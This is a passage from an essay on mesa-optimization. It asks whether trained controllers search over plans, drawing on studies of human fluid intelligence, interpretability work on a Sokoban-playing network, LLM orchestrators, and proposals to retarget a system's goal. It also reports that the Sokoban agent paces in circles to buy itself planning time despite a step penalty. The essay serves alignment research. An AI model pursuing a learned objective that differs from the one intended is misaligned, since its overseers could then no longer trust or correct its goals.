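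With sequences of ten actions, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 million. A scoring controller with the same perfect values would take the highest-scoring action at each step and reach the end. Few practical systems search this naively, though. TD-MPC2 includes action sequences from its policy network among its candidates, but it still plans only a few steps ahead.

These results suggest that $f(x)$ in the 2019 model should include both the training needed to learn a search procedure and the training needed to produce evaluations that stay accurate under search, which tends to find their errors. One commenter on the 2019 argument had similarly argued that search generalizes well only if a system can accurately identify its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are.

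However, the study doesn't test the 2019 model's main claim, that search is worthwhile when most tasks are new, because it evaluated the agents on the same tasks they trained on. Engineers also built the study's search procedure, which may differ in compute use and reliability from one that a network learns.

### The human example

The 2019 paper applies its model to people, its main example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution had to spread its optimization over a huge variety of situations, so the policies it tuned directly, such as those of plants, had to stay simple. Human brains, however, could do some of the optimizing themselves. In the discussion of the 2022 essay, a commenter argued that no bundle of heuristics could have built a steam engine without long trial and error. The essay's author thought people owe their success mainly to culture, which lets them accumulate knowledge across generations,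 rather than to unusual skill at search.

Neuroscientists consider the multiple-demand network a candidate for the part of the brain that organizes new tasks. This set of mostly frontal and parietal regions becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, including holding things in memory, switching between tasks and solving unfamiliar problems. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* reports that, in data from 449 people, responses to three kinds of demand overlapped most strongly in ten regions of each hemisphere.

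Some descriptions of this network make it sound much like a configuring controller. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* connects it with the idea that complex thought needs a flexible structure to "select, modify, and assemble each cognitive step on demand". In *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity*, Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara (2020) similarly propose a core process that organizes the components of a mental operation into the structure a task requires.

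John Duncan of the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit thinks that the ability to divide problems into parts is central to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying much on prior knowledge. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with matrix problems, which show a grid of abstract figures with one missing. In a two-by-two grid, the solver works out how the top left figure changes into the top right one, then applies the same change to the bottom left figure.

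In 2017, Duncan and three colleagues tested his idea with a modified version. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that each figure had three features, and that adults drew the missing figure instead of choosing it from a list. This let them work out and draw one feature at a time, without having to remember the others. One experiment had no time limit. The combined layout showed all three features in a single grid, while the separated layout used a different grid for each feature.

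Adults with low fluid intelligence still made many errors in the combined layout, but these errors largely disappeared in the separated one. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, also reports that performance on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The unit's later summary, *a core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), concludes that standard tests measure the ability to divide a problem into separate, easily solved parts.

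O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten. The children also did better with the separated layout, but those with lower fluid intelligence didn't benefit more than the others. This weakens the evidence for Duncan's interpretation in children. If difficulty with splitting problems were the main reason for a low score, low scorers should gain the most when someone else does the splitting.

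Even the adult result doesn't distinguish configuring from searching, because splitting a problem makes search easier too. If each of the three features could take five forms, someone searching through complete figures would have up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 candidates to consider, compared with 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 for someone who dealt with each feature separately. The separated layout should therefore help both people who compare candidates and people who apply a rule directly. The experiment also doesn't show how people find a good way to split a problem, and they might do so by trying several.

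Studies that track eye or mouse movements come closer to separating the two. O'Brien and colleagues describe two strategies children use when a problem comes with possible answers. Some work out the answer first and look for it among the options, while others compare the options with the grid and eliminate the wrong ones. Children who work out the answer first do better. Eliminating options is a kind of search, so more successful solvers seem to rely less on that kind. But they may still try out several rules in their heads before settling on one.

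Another finding fits configuring modules a little better than search. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that people with low fluid intelligence make more errors when a task has more rules, even if they know that some of the rules don't currently apply. Selecting the right rule could get harder as the set grows, but a pure search over actions shouldn't, because rules that don't apply add no outcomes worth comparing. However, a planner that had trouble keeping irrelevant options out of its search would make similar errors.

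Studies of brain damage can test whether the network is necessary for fluid intelligence or merely active at the same time. In patients with localized damage, *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) linked the losses to specific frontal and parietal areas. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* summarizes this line of work as showing that more damage to the network predicts a larger deficit, while damage to nearby language regions does not. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a study of 241 patients, also associated general intelligence with a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the connections between them.

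In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave a matrix test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and the effect was stronger for damage on the right side. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected scores.

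Their comparison would have struggled to detect a difference, because only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network. The researchers also measured the extent of network damage as the share of a patient's total damage that fell inside the network. A patient who lost 5 cubic centimetres of tissue, all of it in the network, would score 100%, while one who lost 60, half of it in the network, would score 50% despite losing six times as much of the network. Still, the study was large, and it makes the link between the whole network and fluid intelligence less certain than its proponents suggest.

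Fluid intelligence may also be only part of what people need to organize everyday activities. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, cite earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor performance on several classic laboratory tests but not on a more naturalistic task. If so, a controller good at assembling the steps of a puzzle wouldn't necessarily be good at managing a day's errands.

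Lesions can show which regions a person needs for a task, but not what those regions compute. Damage to a planning controller and damage to a dispatching controller could both leave someone unable to solve matrix problems. Brain imaging has a similar limitation. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* compared brain activity when people moved their eyes through a maze in several steps with activity during similar movements that required no decisions about a goal. The maze activated the multiple-demand network more. The network may have been comparing possible routes, but it would also be active if it only kept track of the goal and selected the next move to suit it. A more informative experiment would keep the number of moves and rules the same and vary how many routes people have to compare to find the best one.

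## What has been found inside trained controllers

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can record every number inside them, change some, and rerun them. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that plays a puzzle game, and found something close to a search. There is less evidence on learned controllers that direct modules, and most of it doesn't settle whether they search.

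### What would count as finding search

If the warehouse robot at the closed door has a planning controller, its activations (the numbers its network computes from the current input) should contain plans, and at some point more than one. The controller should evaluate these plans by their predicted results, so that a pallet behind the door counts against going through it. The plans should also affect behaviour, so if we overwrite the stored plan with one that uses the side door, the robot should go there.

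Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar test. They count a system as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Earlier definitions also required an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement because they wanted to study model-free agents, which by definition don't have one.

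Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activations and editing those activations changes the network's actions to match. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best.

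A controller that only dispatches could still pass the test for a causally represented plan. It might look up a whole sequence of calls, store it and follow it. We could then read the sequence from the controller's activations and change its behaviour by overwriting the sequence, even though the controller never compared that sequence with any other. Whether a controller is dispatching or planning therefore depends mostly on whether it evaluates alternatives, which is also the hardest part to test.

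*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives several reasons for this. Researchers often read a network's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from them. A probe for "king safety" in a chess network might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Changing the activations is a better test, but it is hard to change one concept without damaging others. It isn't clear, for example, how to make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

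The candidates in a controller's search may also not look like plans. Before considering any complete itinerary, someone preparing for a long trip can work out that they need to book a flight and get to the airport. A warehouse robot could search over which doors have to be open, and a researcher looking for sequences of module calls would miss that search. A negative result therefore shows only that the network doesn't search in a form that the method can detect.

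NicholasKees and janus also point out that some architectures are better suited to search than others. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves only upward through the layers during a single prediction, so if a search needs its evaluation function five times, training has to build that function in five places. A recurrent network can run the same layers repeatedly, which makes it a more promising place to look for search.

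### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and co-authors introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Training was model-free, so nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure. Guez and co-authors argued that it plans, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, Guez and co-authors didn't define planning precisely, and a large set of good heuristics might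 produce similar behaviour.

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC of their own and tried to read its plans. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Their probe gives each answer $k$ a score,

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y},$$

where $g_{x,y}$ stands for the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square at $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ for 32 learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. With five answers, the probe has only 160 parameters, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle by itself. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

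Next, the researchers changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations for a square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

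| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes often worked too, so part of the effect in the first layer may come from simply disturbing the network. The difference in the third layer is too large for that explanation.

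Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock. Editing the player's own direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. The network therefore seems to plan mainly the boxes' movements and fit the player's steps around them.

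When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This suggests that the network evaluates plans, but a dispatcher that looks up a new plan at every step would also recover.

### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which let it run its layers 15 more times. Over those steps, the plans they decoded predicted its later actions steadily better. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as the plans appeared.

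In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Much of the benefit came from avoiding an early push that would have made the level unsolvable. The network had also learned to gain extra time by itself, often walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points.

The researchers tested whether this pacing was only a mistake. When they made the network wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that were penalized less for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. The plan also changed about 60% faster during circles than at comparable times in other games.

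A lookup table gains nothing from waiting, because the same situation always leads to the same row. The results therefore rule out the simplest kind of dispatcher. But a network could also use the time to improve a single plan with a series of heuristics, without comparing it to other plans.

### Whether it compares plans

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples, and they describe it as qualitative. In one example, the network first planned an obvious route for a box, which turned out to be impossible, and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box it would push to which target.

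In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search. They found no sign that it held two plans at once, and no values it might use to choose between plans. The extra time a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but probably did so by counting the squares the player was going to step on.

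A year later, several of the same researchers examined the network's weights directly and reached a different conclusion (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which stores one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. In one of them, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right. When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced the number solved by only 10.5%.

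They describe how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Learned weights extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into an obstacle and erase it, which lets another path grow.
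4. If two paths take the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the last step on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were present at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active.

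The researchers tested the third step by making the negative numbers at a wall positive. The network then kept the blocked path and planned to push the box straight through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the same change kept the path from fading in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for channels that hold the next few moves.

So the network does consider alternatives, and it drops some of them because of where they lead. The 2024 study probably missed this because it looked for a separate value for each plan, whereas the strength of a path in the network also serves as its evaluation. The study's negative result illustrates the problem with such results that NicholasKees and janus had described.

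### Whether it has an objective

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say it settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They argue that the numbers in the path channels resemble a learned value function, like the warehouse robot's score of 0.81 for opening the door. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them, obstacles weaken the paths that run into them, and the network generally follows the strongest path.

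These numbers don't quite match the reward, however. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each step, so longer paths should have lower values, but a path's strength doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short paths because they take less time to build, and a finished path suppresses competing paths.

The researchers checked this on a level with two routes for a box, one 7 squares long and the other 13. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, even though it would earn less reward. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

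The network clearly meets the 2019 definition's requirement of a search over candidates, but it is less clear whether its objective is "explicitly represented". It represents targets and obstacles explicitly, but its preference for short paths is only a result of how it builds them. It also evaluates plans as it builds them, so no separate component ranks finished plans. I would still call it a planner with an only partly explicit objective, and the best-documented candidate for a mesa-optimizer among the systems discussed here.

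The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. They studied only one network in detail, though they found the same main components in four others that they trained separately. They did understand the network well enough to correct a fault. In long zigzag levels, paths faded before they reached the target, and the network failed on any such level larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve levels of up to 25 × 25.

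The DRC chooses single moves rather than modules, so it isn't a configuring controller. But it shows that model-free training can produce a search that nobody programmed. We therefore can't assume that a learned controller dispatches just because its designers didn't build in a search.

### A controller that steers another network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built a controller whose modules are ways of steering a second network. They compare it to the "configurator" in JEPA, Yann LeCun's proposed architecture. The configurator adjusts a general world model and policy to suit the current task.

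The researchers first trained the second network, the base model, to predict the next action of agents that visit coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots, called ants, that had to control each joint. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was going. Even so, on the grid, a probe could predict an agent's current destination from the base model's activations, and it became more accurate as the model received more of the agent's movements.

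They then found that they could set the destination themselves, by changing the activations $e$ halfway through the base model:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

Here $U$ is a matrix, and the researchers trained one for each destination. With the matrix for blue, the model walked to the blue place and avoided the walls. The researchers got it to complete longer sequences than those in training, and in new orders, by switching matrices at the right times. Each matrix therefore works like a call to the warehouse robot's driving module with a particular destination.

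Up to this point, the researchers chose the matrices. They next trained a metacontroller to produce them. At each time step, it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ for a new matrix, and a switching unit produces a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The code it actually uses is

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}.$$

If the old code is 2 and the proposed code is 6, a $\beta_t$ of 0 keeps the 2, a $\beta_t$ of 1 replaces it with the 6, and a $\beta_t$ of 0.5 gives 4. Real codes contain several numbers, and the formula applies to each one. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix.

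For this stage, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the base model and trained the metacontroller to help it predict recorded actions. The metacontroller received the whole recording, including future steps, but training penalized it for putting too much information into its codes. It learned to keep $\beta_t$ near 0 most of the time and to raise it to about 1 when the agent changed destination, although nobody had labelled those moments. When the researchers trained both networks together instead, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again.

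A controller can't use future data when it acts, so the researchers replaced the part that proposes codes with a policy that uses only past data. They also made the switch all-or-nothing, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning with a single reward for completing an entire sequence of destinations.

Choosing destinations makes this kind of reward much easier to find. There are only 4³ = 64 ways to choose three destinations in a row from four options, compared with 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways to choose 30 steps from four possible moves. The base model's training improves these odds, but it still succeeded only about once in a million attempts when sampling individual actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore failed, while the new method reached a high success rate both on the grid and with the ant. None of the alternatives the researchers tested learned the tasks within a million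 attempts, including a version that had to choose a new code at every time step. That version started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve enough.

The base optimizer, not the controller, searches through many sequences during training. Once trained, the policy produces a code from what it has seen so far, and the system keeps that code until the switch opens. This fits dispatching best. The design has no score for each possible destination and no step that compares predicted outcomes. The tasks don't require either, since the order of the destinations is fixed. A policy that has learned "blue, then red, then green" only has to track its place in the sequence.

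But the policy is a neural network, so it could contain a hidden comparison, as the DRC does. A better test would let the agent visit the places in any order, reward short routes and use a new layout each time. If the policy plans, researchers should be able to decode more than one order from its activations before the first move. They could then edit the activations to make one route seem blocked and see whether the policy chooses a different first destination. If they could decode only the current destination, it would be more likely that the policy is just dispatching, though failing to find other orders wouldn't prove it.

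Even if the policy only dispatches, the base model might search for a way around the walls. The system would then resemble the warehouse robot, whose controller looks up destinations without comparing them and uses a module to find routes.

### Language models that direct other models

In some recent systems, the controller is a language model and its modules are other language models or software tools. Such a controller, or orchestrator, may be much less capable than the modules it calls.

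*ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for good results, efficiency and following the user's tool preferences. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. This supports Barnett's view that a system can get much of its competence from its subroutines.

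But the score doesn't show how the orchestrator chooses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the price of the model called is subtracted whether or not the answer is correct. A cheap model is right 60% of the time and costs 0.1, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and costs 0.3. The expected rewards are 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so training should favour calling the strong model. A dispatching controller would learn to send this type of question to the strong model, a scoring controller would learn the two expected rewards, and a planning controller would predict the result of each call and subtract the price.

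If the strong model's price rises to 0.5, its expected reward falls to 0.4. A planning controller that receives the new price should switch to the cheap model immediately. The other two would keep calling the strong model unless their training had included changing prices. This exception matters for *ToolOrchestra* because its training rewarded following different preferences. An orchestrator that obeys a request to use the cheap tool may simply have learned to follow such requests.

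The reported results are therefore compatible with all three types, and dispatching is the simplest explanation. To tell the types apart, researchers would have to change something that stayed constant in training and check whether the orchestrator's activations contain predicted results for several calls. They could also compare its scores for naming each model with the reward each call earns. A language model scores every possible next word, but this alone doesn't make it a scoring controller in a useful sense, for the same reason that scoring every label doesn't make an image classifier an optimizer.

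In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) present an orchestrator from Sakana AI. They describe it as a language model that reasons about subtasks and "collaboration topologies", the ways in which the other models can work together. It discovers coordination strategies by itself through reinforcement learning.

This description sounds more like planning. If the Conductor writes that one model should draft a program and another should check it, it has produced a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. But it could have learned this as a standard arrangement for programming tasks. It would be searching if it considered several arrangements, predicted how well each would work and chose one on that basis.

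A language model can compare arrangements in writing, but the written comparison might not determine its choice. Researchers could test this by editing the text. If the model writes that arrangement A will probably succeed and arrangement B will probably fail, they could swap the two predictions and let it continue. If the written comparison determines the choice, the model should now choose B. If it still chooses A, something else determined the choice. A model that writes down just one arrangement might still have compared several internally. This wouldn't be very surprising, since Kobayashi and colleagues cite evidence that language models plan ahead when they write rhyming poems.

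The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a later family of orchestrators based partly on the Conductor. These orchestrators build a different workflow for each query from a pool of expert models. One version balances quality against speed, and the other prioritizes quality on difficult, multi-step tasks. According to the report, the system can also add new expert models as they become available.

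A controller that builds a workflow for each query could be planning, or it could be a dispatcher that matches types of query to types of workflow. One way to tell these apart is to give the orchestrator accurate descriptions of several expert models it has never called. A dispatcher might have learned to give each task, such as programming or checking, to the model whose description suits that task best.

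Suppose the best programming model writes in a language that the best checking model can't read. Choosing the best model for each step then produces a workflow that fails. A controller that plans by predicting the result of the whole workflow should instead choose a pair of slightly worse models that can work together, even on its first attempt. Researchers could look for the rejected pair in the controller's activations or written reasoning, and change the prediction that led to the rejection. If the controller then chose the rejected pair, that would be good evidence that it had compared the two pairs.

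## Whether the controller's goal can be changed

A researcher who can find a controller's plans in its activations might also be able to find its goal and replace it. Retargeting a system means changing its goal while keeping its competence. If this worked, engineers could correct a badly trained goal without retraining the system. Retargeting is only possible if they can change the goal separately from everything else the system has learned, and if the rest of the system also works for other goals.

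### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth proposed doing this to advanced AI systems in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers often say that their alignment schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools, which show what a network is computing. Wentworth argued that with such tools we could skip the complicated schemes and align a system directly:

1. Find the system's internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as its user's intention.
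2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve that concept.

He called this "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would set the mesa-objective themselves, which would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that the mesa-objective differs from the base objective. They would still have to choose a good objective.

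Wentworth states the first two of the following assumptions, and the other two follow from what he means by a retargetable search:

- The system has a usable concept of the target. He relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world end up with much the same concepts.
- Training has produced a general-purpose search process, as "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues it might.
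- The goal is separable, so engineers can change it without damaging the search or the system's knowledge.
- The search also works for goals other than the one it had in training.

Wentworth expected that engineers would have to write the target in the system's own concepts and retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a half-formed search wouldn't pursue something else. He didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. More than three years later, the outline of his research programme in *The Plan* (2025) still ended with retargeting the search.

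### Where the plans come from

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah objected that choosing between plans may explain only a small part of a model's success. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its success depends mostly on which plans it generates.

Suppose a warehouse robot compares ten plans for each order, and a learned component proposes them. Parcels almost always went to bay A in training, so only 1% of the proposals end at bay B. If engineers change the goal to bay B, the chance that at least one of the ten plans is useful is

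$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096.$$

In the other 90% of cases, the robot correctly concludes that none of its plans achieves the goal. With 100 proposals, the chance that at least one is useful rises to 63%.

Wentworth thought Shah was picturing search as guessing and checking. He pointed to A*, which uses a heuristic to decide which routes to explore first. Shah answered that retargeting A* would mean changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that good heuristics are very specific to a goal. Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest path to any destination is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the destination is. A robot that proposed routes this way could propose routes to bay B as easily as to bay A.

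Another commenter gave a harder case, the chess program Stockfish. It combines search, which can be given a new goal, with heuristics that only help it win. If its new goal were to have as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would be useless and someone would have to recompute its endgame table. The commenter expected specialized heuristics to speed a system up so much that a general search couldn't compete. A reply accepted this for narrow systems but argued that most of the danger comes from general ones, which must handle many different tasks.

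Shah also described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. One is a single search with a fixed goal. The other has a part that formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine, which makes it very similar to a configuring controller. Wentworth said he meant roughly the second. This surprised Shah, who wouldn't have called such a system a mesa-optimizer and asked "what would its mesa objective be?" He also asked whether the plan was to replace the part that chooses subgoals with a fixed goal. He wondered why, if that didn't cripple the system, training hadn't already done the same, with reward as the fixed goal.

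Wentworth answered that a good search process calls itself to solve subproblems, and that engineers should retarget only the outermost call. A robot searching for a way to deliver a parcel might start a second search for a way through a door. Engineers would change the goal of the first search and let it set the goal of the second. Shah found this architecture plausible and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail on it, though he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on.

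In a control-only architecture, however, the outermost call isn't a search, so the only searches engineers could retarget are those inside modules. If they permanently set the route-finder's goal to bay B, the robot would drive there even when its controller sent it to a shelf to collect a parcel.

### From bay A to bay B

Suppose the warehouse robot is next to a shelf, with an empty gripper and a parcel within reach. It can make four calls: pick up the parcel, drive to bay A, drive to bay B, and put the parcel down. There are again 4³ = 64 sequences of three calls. The robot has always delivered parcels to bay A, but they now need to go to bay B.

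A planning controller predicts where each of the 64 sequences would leave the parcel. Exactly one sequence leaves it at bay A, and exactly one at bay B. Engineers replace the test "parcel at bay A" with "parcel at bay B", and the controller scores the 64 final states again. It needs no new predictions, because the goal doesn't affect what the calls do. But its existing predictions about bay B have to be right. If the robot never went to bay B in training, the controller's model might not include the step at the bay's entrance.

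A scoring controller that trained only for bay A has a more serious problem, because a new order doesn't change its scores. Suppose training gave a reward of 1 for putting the parcel down at bay A, with the usual factor of 0.9 per extra call. Once the robot is holding the parcel, driving to bay A scores 0.9, and driving to bay B scores 0.81 because the robot would then have to drive on to bay A. Even if someone carried the robot to bay B with the parcel in its gripper, it would leave again. Driving to bay A would score 0.9, while putting the parcel down would score only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, because the robot would have to pick it up again, drive to bay A and put it down there. The scores are accurate only for the old goal, so the engineers have to retrain the controller or find some other way to replace the scores.

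They could have avoided this by training the controller on several destinations and giving it the current one as an input. It would then learn $Q(s,g,o)$, where $g$ is the goal, instead of $Q(s,o)$. Researchers call such systems goal-conditioned. When the order changed to bay B, the same network would give 0.9 to driving to bay B and 0.81 to driving to bay A.

How well this works for a new goal depends on the range of goals in training and on how the system represents them. If the controller learned arbitrary labels for bays A, B and C, it has no basis for scoring calls when the label is D. If it receives coordinates instead, it may handle a new bay between two familiar ones, but probably not one in a building with a different layout.

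Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, represent a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. They prove that these times are enough to recover the best way of reaching the goal. For example, if bay B is three minutes from the main aisle and seven from the side aisle, and the robot is equally close to both aisles, it should take the main one. The method consistently improved performance across 20 tasks. But it represents goals of reaching a particular state, so it has no obvious way to represent "deliver the parcel without disturbing anyone".

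A dispatching controller may need changes in several places. Suppose its table has these two rows:

- Holding a parcel and not at bay A: drive to bay A.
- Holding a parcel and at bay A: put it down.

If engineers change only the call in the first row, to "drive to bay B", the robot drives to bay B and then keeps calling the driving module because it still isn't at bay A. They also have to change the conditions in both rows. The earlier dispatcher with a stored destination needs only a new entry in its memory slot, so redirecting it to bay B is as easy as redirecting the planner.

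None of these controllers can do more than its modules allow. Let $R$ be the set of final states that the robot can reach through some sequence of calls. For any goal $U$ that engineers install,

$$U(s_{\text{final}}) \le \max_{s \in R} U(s).$$

$R$ depends on the modules and the building, and changing the goal doesn't add to it. If bay B is upstairs and the driving module can't climb stairs, none of the 64 sequences gets the parcel there. The planner gives them all a score of 0, a scorer retrained for the new goal never receives a reward, and even a perfectly edited table only sends the robot to the foot of the stairs. If the driving module reaches bay B on 70% of trips and gets stuck permanently on the rest, no controller can deliver more than 70% of the parcels.

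### The maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a trained network without retraining it. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train the network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right.

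Mini and colleagues first asked whether the network's choice between the cheese and the corner was predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated, three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the routes separated, so the researchers describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

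The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each storing a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high numbers near the cheese. They then replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mainly, though not only, by tracking the cheese.

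Next, they changed one of 32,768 numbers to +5.5. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number. But it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. It was also harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right.

To measure reliability, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For each target, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led directly to it:

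$$P = \sqrt[n]{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}.$$

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability of each move along the path to the target was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The chance of walking straight to the target is much lower. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, that chance would be 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%, and with 0.695 it would be 2.6%, though the network could also arrive less directly. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

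They also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If each vector simply controlled the strength of one goal, adding and subtracting it should both have had an effect.

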